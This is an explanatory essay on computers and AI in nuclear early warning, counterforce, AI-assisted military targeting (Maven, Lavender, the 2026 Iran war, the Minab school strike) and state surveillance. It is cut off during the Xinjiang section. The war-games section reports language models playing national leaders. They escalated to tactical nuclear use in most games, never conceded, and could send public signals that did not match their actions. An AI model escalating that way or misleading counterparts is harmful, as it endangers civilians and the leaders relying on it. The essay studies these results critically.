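Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the American missile warning system to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two rely on different physics, something that fools a satellite is unlikely to fool a radar as well.

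Computers analyse the signals and pass the results to command posts. In 1980 there were four posts: NORAD's in Colorado; one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; one at the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. All four received some data directly from the satellites and from the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts.

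When a signal looks odd, duty officers discuss it by telephone in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thinks the threat may be real, a "threat assessment conference" brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" adds the president. Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to other sources of heat, so the officers confer often. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference. As of October 1980, nobody had called a missile attack conference.

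### How many minutes?

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose, in round numbers, that satellites need one minute to detect it, officers need three to assess the signal, and aides need five to reach the president and explain the options. If sending the order and launching American missiles takes another five, the president has 16 minutes to decide. The National Security Archive puts the warning from the early radars at about 15 minutes. With five of those needed for the launch, a president who waited for radar confirmation would have ten minutes at most.

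A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes. The steps above take 14 minutes, so there would be no time to decide. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, as Hart and Goldwater pointed out, so the warning system might work properly for only a short part of an attack.

But the president has to hurry only if the United States means to launch before the enemy's missiles land. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980) that the country should be able to absorb a very large attack and respond when the president chose, rather than in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. According to the National Security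 Archive, Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, believed that policy had instead moved toward faster launch. He thought safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack had weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while under attack.

Soviet leaders had even less time. Their radars and satellites gave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, but the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in Europe could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. One Soviet response was Perimeter, a partly automatic system. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter concentrated power because so few people had to agree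 to a launch. It may also have made false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who knew that their deaths would not prevent retaliation could wait before ordering a launch.

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter explaining the false alarm of 9 November 1979. NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because the satellites and radars that reported to them directly were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Ten fighters took off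 because of the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board.

NORAD had known that testing software on the live computers was risky. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

Accounts of this alarm disagree about its cause, the military response and the timing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive rejects this version, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber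 crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) also says bomber and missile forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

Brown had the best access to the records, but his government also had a reason to sound calm. NATO was about to vote on new nuclear missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told American diplomats to stress that human judgement could override malfunctions, in case the Soviet Union used the alarm to turn allies against the missiles. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter that, according to reports, neither the president nor the defense secretary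 had heard about the alarm at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Even if he was right, a computer fault had caused a new dispute between two hostile governments.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next half-hour to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The number at SAC quickly jumped to 200, and after six minutes the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed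 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater said he wanted to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. The president's emergency plane had already taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

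A faulty chip caused the false warnings. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what their computers were sending. The error had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again. Some displays also showed counts of 6 and 9,000 missiles, which a chip that only inserted twos doesn't obviously explain.

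The chip was only part of the problem. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. In 1979 NORAD had begun using a new system with 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The Air Force and Joint Chiefs had made it use standard machines that were not designed for such urgent work. *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), a memo from national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski to Carter, had counted only seven false alarms since 1960. The cluster in 1979 and 1980 suggests that the new computers made false alarms more frequent, but the comparison is shaky because equipment probably produced false data two or three times a year and nobody had kept records of it, as Hart and Goldwater found.

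The records also conflict on the alarm of 6 June. GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon, puts the response below that level. The memo is probably right, because Hart and Goldwater do not list such a conference either.

### Who got the 3 a.m. call?

The National Security Archive quotes an account of one false alarm from these years by Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later ran the CIA. Gates says that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everybody would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected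 no launches.

The Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the story better, because that month's alarm began at nearly the same hour and SAC's screen showed roughly the same number of missiles. A National Security Archive headline also quotes Odom calling that night's conference "eerie". Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account in a book published 16 years later, and memories of different nights may have merged. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another alarm, on 3 October 1979, set off when a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom learned that a submarine missile might be coming from off Oregon and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

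The date matters less than how the warning travelled. By the official account, neither alarm came close to reaching the president, because nobody convened a missile attack conference. But if Gates is right, a false warning passed along an informal chain of phone calls and came within a minute of reaching Carter.

### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellites' view had looked like engine heat. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had to judge the report before radar could have detected a missile. He thought a real American attack would use far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived.

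Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, though he could not have launched anything himself, and Russian officials later argued that retaliation would have needed confirmation from several sources. Still, if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, he would have put pressure on frightened people with little time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Pershing missiles were due in Europe within months. The evidence is weaker than for the American alarms because much of it comes from what Petrov and other officers said years later.

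### How close were these alarms to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms came nowhere near causing a nuclear war. Officers had noticed that the sensors showed no attack, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and that different command posts were seeing different attacks. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980), a State Department official, compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in any decision to retaliate. According to Time, Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to anything irreversible.

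Brown's "no chance" was too strong. GAO thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and Scott Sagan argued that they could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more tense. A short record without a launch doesn't rule out a serious risk. If each of ten alarms had a one in ten chance of ending in war, there would still be about a one in three chance of avoiding war through all ten. The true chance per alarm was probably much lower, because the American alarms stopped several steps before anybody could have ordered a launch. But it would have been higher in a crisis, and there is little data from crises.

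Repeated false alarms can also lead officers to ignore a real warning, as Brown worried they would. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

The same system also often calmed people down. In March 1980 it detected four Soviet missiles, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The missiles were real, but officers soon established that they were part of an exercise. Soviet test launches regularly led officers to confer, but Brown told Carter that they quickly dismissed most launches because the missiles were flying in harmless directions (Brown 1980, *False Missile Alerts*). Without good warning, governments would have to protect their weapons in other ways, such as keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times, as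 the United States did in the 1960s. Crashes of these bombers in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

Computers caused several of these alarms, but they also carried the satellite and radar data that showed the alarms were false. They were dangerous mainly because both countries had plans to launch within minutes, whereas a faulty chip would pose little danger to a country that could safely wait an hour.

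### Finding the other side's weapons

A government is more likely to hold its fire if it believes its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers are making this harder to believe. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Better guidance and fuses make warheads more accurate, and better sensors and data processing make weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance in 2017.

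The effect is large when an attacker fires two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying the silo, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so about 83 of 100 silos would survive. If each has an 80% chance, the figure rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and only about four would survive. This assumes the two warheads fail independently, which is optimistic for the attacker, since a single map error or software fault could make both miss.

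A country that fears such an attack might move its missiles out of their bases during a crisis, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as it gets a warning. Each step makes its weapons harder to destroy but makes an accident or false alarm more dangerous. Counterforce therefore weakens crisis stability even if nobody intends to strike first.

Critics reply that silos are easier to target than mobile missiles, which trucks can move between satellite passes and hide in tunnels or forests. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a launcher. Methods for hunting launchers have improved since then. Israel said it destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in June 2025, but it controlled much of the airspace, and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire. A first strike on a nuclear power would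 have to destroy far more than half, because the surviving missiles could be used to retaliate.

Submarines are even harder to find, though American forces secretly followed some Soviet ones during the Cold War. A single surviving submarine can destroy dozens of targets. Defenders can use computers too. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has argued that AI may help the side that hides, by planning decoys and feeding false data to the other side's sensors.

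These replies are strong for Russia and the United States, which have large arsenals and many submarines, but weaker for a country like North Korea, which has few weapons and a small territory to hide them in. But even a large power may fear an attack that would probably fail, because it can't be sure what the other side has found with its computers.

### AI in warning and planning

Governments reveal little about AI in their nuclear forces. NORAD has used machine learning to combine data from different radars, much of which had gone unused. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help his staff sort information and give leaders options faster, but would not make the decision. That November, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

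That promise does not cover the information on which a president decides. In June 1980 the false data was easy to doubt because it was crude. The simulated attack of 1979 was more convincing because engineers had designed it to look real, and officers rejected it because they could also see the raw satellite and radar data. An AI system that merged all the sensors into one polished assessment could remove this check and send the same mistake to every command post. It could also detect disagreement between sensors faster than a tired officer would. The effect depends largely on whether officers can still see the separate sources.

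### Language models in nuclear war games

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

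In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or made a large concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because real leaders would also have a deadline.

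It is less clear how far the results apply to real crises. Payne ran only 21 games, with three models, in scenarios that put heavy pressure on both sides. The models probably treated the scenarios as games in which nobody would die. Payne also didn't have people play the same games, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful.

Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the model and the task. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but chose some different actions, and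 the models' simulated advisers argued with each other less than real people did.

Armed forces are more likely to use a model as an adviser than to let it make a president's decisions, and these games mostly don't test models as advisers. A more useful experiment would give officers a false missile warning and ten minutes to assess it, provide half of them with a model's advice, and count how many in each group believed the warning.

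## What happens when machines propose targets faster than people can check them?

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had about seven minutes to decide whether an aircraft approaching from Iran was attacking them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Its combat system, Aegis, combined radar and radio signals into one picture, and it correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian code. But men in the control room told the captain that a fighter was descending towards the ship. He fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

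The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew expected an attack and, under stress, interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The displays made this easier because an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, *Newsweek*, 2026) notes that investigations blamed overwhelmed people and that there was essentially no AI at the time. Aegis supplied accurate information faster than the crew could absorb it, and newer systems also recommend what to attack.

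### From a sensor to a strike

Targeting software is usually a decision-support system: it gathers data and recommends actions, which a person formally approves. Suppose an army is looking for a truck that carries missiles. The software collects feeds from drones, radar, satellites and written reports. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, marks anything in the drone video that looks like the truck. The system then ranks the truck against other possible targets, for instance by how dangerous it is or how soon it might move, and proposes a weapon within range. An officer, often with a lawyer's advice, decides whether the truck is a lawful target and whether an attack would harm too many civilians. After the strike, someone should examine new images to see what the weapon hit.

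Computers have greatly sped up collecting data, detecting and ranking targets, and matching them to weapons, but they have sped up the officer's decision and the check afterwards less. Early mistakes also carry into later steps. If an old database entry lists a clinic as a barracks, the software may rank the "barracks" sensibly, choose a suitable weapon and supply accurate coordinates. The officer is then the main safeguard, but may be looking at the same old entry.

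### Trusting the machine too much

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from their computer, but in March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew in Kuwait acted on a computer's error. Their system classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an enemy missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to respond, fired and killed both airmen.

Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance "automation bias". In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about two thirds of the students followed it, although other instruments showed that it was wrong. The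 students were not trained officers, but airline pilots made the same kinds of mistake in similar experiments.

An officer's approval is most useful when the officer examines the evidence independently. That takes time and may also require access to the original video or intelligence report. An officer who sees only a marked location, a score and a recommended weapon has little basis for disagreeing.

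### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project trained its first models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the military introduced them in Iraq and Syria and at an air base in Somalia in December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), also drawing on Manson's book, reports that in unfamiliar terrain the early models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%.

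A correct detection can still contribute to a mistake, as may have happened during a raid in Syria in 2019. While American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

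Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings the feeds together on one screen. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and roughly twice as many by September, seven months into a war with Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme of record, and the ceiling on its contract had already risen above $1 billion, Harper reports.

The American military has kept poor track of what this software does. In February 2024 its aircraft struck sites in Iraq, and an official later said that "computer vision" had helped identify threats, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The Defense Department eventually accepted that the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first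 civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such records, the military can't tell whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, gathers public reports of each alleged American strike in Somalia and counts the minimum number of civilians killed. For its November 2026 analysis, Shabibi tried to make up for the missing records by comparing the counts for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those for the two years after.

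| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of about 39 civilian deaths per hundred strikes, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so come from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes in the earlier period that the difference could easily be chance.

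It is also unclear why strikes increased. Maven was meant to find targets faster, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. But in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These looser rules were in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Some of the strikes may also not have been American, since several countries operate in Somalia, as New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns.

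Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but a modest reduction would not have been detectable in the same data. A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced. Another would compare strikes in Somalia that used Maven with those that didn't, though the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

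### The dispute over Gaza

Israel has used AI-assisted systems to recommend targets for years, including Gospel and Lavender, as The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* mentions. Gospel proposes buildings and Lavender identifies people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the matches were wrong. At that rate, around 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake.

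The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine every target independently. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because officers in a hurry may skip an examination that the army requires. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened without the army's own records.

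### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to the Washington Institute, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor says they reached 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just fallen out with. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had reduced some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

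The 1,000 targets on the first day work out at one every 86 seconds, and the average over the 38 days was about one every four minutes. Only a single person checking every target in turn would have been limited to 86 seconds each on the first day. If each check took a team two hours, 84 teams working around the clock could get through 1,000 targets in a day, and a military the size of America's could provide that many teams.

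Planners also choose many targets long before a war. Air bases and missile factories do not move, so an officer may have examined one months earlier. The decisions behind the first day's strikes may therefore have been the least hurried, even though the pace was highest that day. Later, crews had to find launchers that had moved that morning, which would have left less time for each one. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how often they rejected one.

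Still, there are good reasons to worry about the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under more pressure to create targets quickly. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will let ten through. If they have to hurry and catch only 40%, they will let 30 through. If the software also proposes three times as many targets, they will let 90 through. The effects of faster proposals and weaker checks can therefore multiply.

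Speed also saved lives on the American side. The head of Air Force special operations said that warnings about Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit, and with AI took two or three seconds. A pilot can often ignore a false warning with little harm, so speed is a much clearer benefit for warnings than for choosing what to bomb.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. A second missile struck the upper floor soon after, after children had moved there. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran interviewed 73 people for its September report and examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war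 crimes* (2026).

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission also said American forces had acted recklessly. That does not mean they knew the building was a school. In May, Cooper said the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

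Published death tolls range from about 150 to at least 175. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted Iranian officials as saying that 168 children had died, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave 168 as the minimum for adults and children together. Later counts are lower and closer together. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The UN mission's figure was at least 156. The best estimate is about 156 deaths, roughly 120 of them children, and the higher numbers probably reflect the confusion of the first weeks. Some reports give a total of about 177, which includes deaths from a strike the same day on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd.

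The most likely cause is an outdated record. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and satellite images show that its building was inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. According to Iran Chamber, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers reportedly turned that data into coordinates without checking it against newer images. Recent satellite images showed that the building was in civilian use, and the school had been online for years.

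AI's part in this is much less clear. Maven was in use that day, and O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But there is no public evidence that Maven or Claude put the school on the list, moved it up the ranking or hid a warning. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and databases.

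Haste may not have been the main problem either. If the school was on a list that planners drew up before the war, they had weeks or months to look at a new photograph. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. But software could also have compared every old entry with recent images and flagged the playground. According to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for such features, so companies don't build them.

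### Does precision spare civilians?

Palantir says that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and there is a reasonable argument for this. In the Second World War, bombers often missed by kilometres, and air forces destroyed whole districts to be sure of hitting a factory. A guided missile can destroy one building and leave the next one standing. Better software might also prevent some mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, describes a pilot who matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly troops. A computer that compared the two locations might have caught the error.

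But accurate weapons don't help when the target is wrong. At Minab, a less accurate missile might have missed the school. Accuracy also does little to protect civilians inside the target. In August 2026 the Defense Department accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

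Greater precision can also reduce the harm from each strike while total harm increases. If an army halves the number of civilians it kills per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it kills 50% more civilians. Whether the software is to blame depends on what the army would have done without it. Civilians are better off if the army would have attacked the same targets with cruder weapons, but worse off if it would have left many of those targets alone. The Somali figures fit the second case slightly better, but they are too weak to settle the question.

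### Does faster targeting make wars harder to stop?

Civilian deaths are terrible in themselves, but mistakes caused by faster targeting could also spread a war by bringing in other countries, or prolong it by making compromise harder. After the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, Chinese crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, though the two governments repaired relations within months. Iran's ambassador has said at the UN that new military technology increases the risk of escalation and miscalculation, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Political leaders, not software, decided to attack Iran and kill Khamenei, and there is no clear case in which a target proposed by a machine widened the war.

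Fast targeting could also shorten a war. If an army can destroy missile launchers before they fire, the other side can do less damage, which leaves less to avenge. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But Turse (2026) argued in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that the war had achieved none of Trump's stated goals. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

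Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Maven can help an officer find and rank a thousand buildings, but it can't predict whether destroying them will make a government surrender. A fast-growing count of destroyed targets looks like progress, so it may encourage leaders to start a war or continue one that isn't working. This seems plausible, but the mistake is older than AI. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy bodies and bombing missions. Bombing has also often failed to produce political results, and *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI.

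So AI may have let the Americans run into the problem sooner, but it did not create it. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the 13,000 strikes "data-centric warfare". But he also said the department had underestimated how long wars would last, and wondered whether its supply chains could support months or years of fighting.

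## Does computerised surveillance make governments more stable?

Governments also use computers to search for people within their own borders. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Informers reported on neighbours and colleagues, and the resulting paper filled over 100 kilometres of shelves. To find out everyone a suspect had met, an officer had to find the right index cards and then read the right folders.

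Computers made all of this cheaper. Phones, bank cards and cameras produce records without any informer, and the records cost very little to store. If a record of one phone call takes up 100 bytes and 300 million people each make ten calls a day, a year of records comes to about 110 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Software can link records that share a name or a number, and search them in seconds. A few analysts can then do work that once took thousands of informers. The police also need the cooperation of fewer people, which matters because an informer could always lie to protect a friend.

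But computers have not replaced everything informers did. A call record can show that two people spoke for an hour, but not that they were planning a strike. Even the Chinese Communist Party still relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

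### The NSA's phone records

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. One programme collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said. Another, called PRISM, collected foreigners' emails and messages from American internet companies.

Analysts searched the phone records by starting with a suspicious number and following its contacts outwards, at first for up to three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated in 2014 that if every phone has 75 new contacts, two steps reach 5,625 numbers and three steps reach more than 420,000.

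The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that the NSA spent billions of dollars and uncovered only one $8,500 donation to al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group. That is a fair summary of the phone programme but not of the NSA's surveillance as a whole. The board thought the collection of foreigners' messages was valuable, and found about 30 cases in which officials first learned of terrorists or plots through those messages.

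Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, thinks the NSA was collecting more data than its staff could read, and that language models have now removed this limit because they can read everything. They probably do solve the shortage of readers, but terrorists are still so rare that they would be hard to identify even for an agency that could read every message.

### A thousand plotters among 100 million people

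Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting violence. The government has a test that flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people flagged will be a plotter. At one week per person, about 2,100 investigators would need a year to check them all.

The list would still be useful, because a person on it is about a thousand times more likely to be a plotter than a person chosen at random. If the police had a second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, using it on everyone on the list would leave about 980 plotters and only 100 innocent people. In practice, two tests that use the same phone records will often make the same mistakes.

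Real tests for plotters are also likely to be much worse than this one, because terrorist plots are few and differ from each other, which leaves little data for training software. Banks can train software to detect card fraud because they see many frauds and soon learn whether each alarm was right.

Most of the 100,000 people will never notice if an analyst looks at each record and closes the file, but if the police arrest everyone on the list, they will lock up about a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

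### Xinjiang

The Chinese government came close to doing this in Xinjiang, a western region home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that the system flagged people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided the front door or had certain foreign messaging apps.

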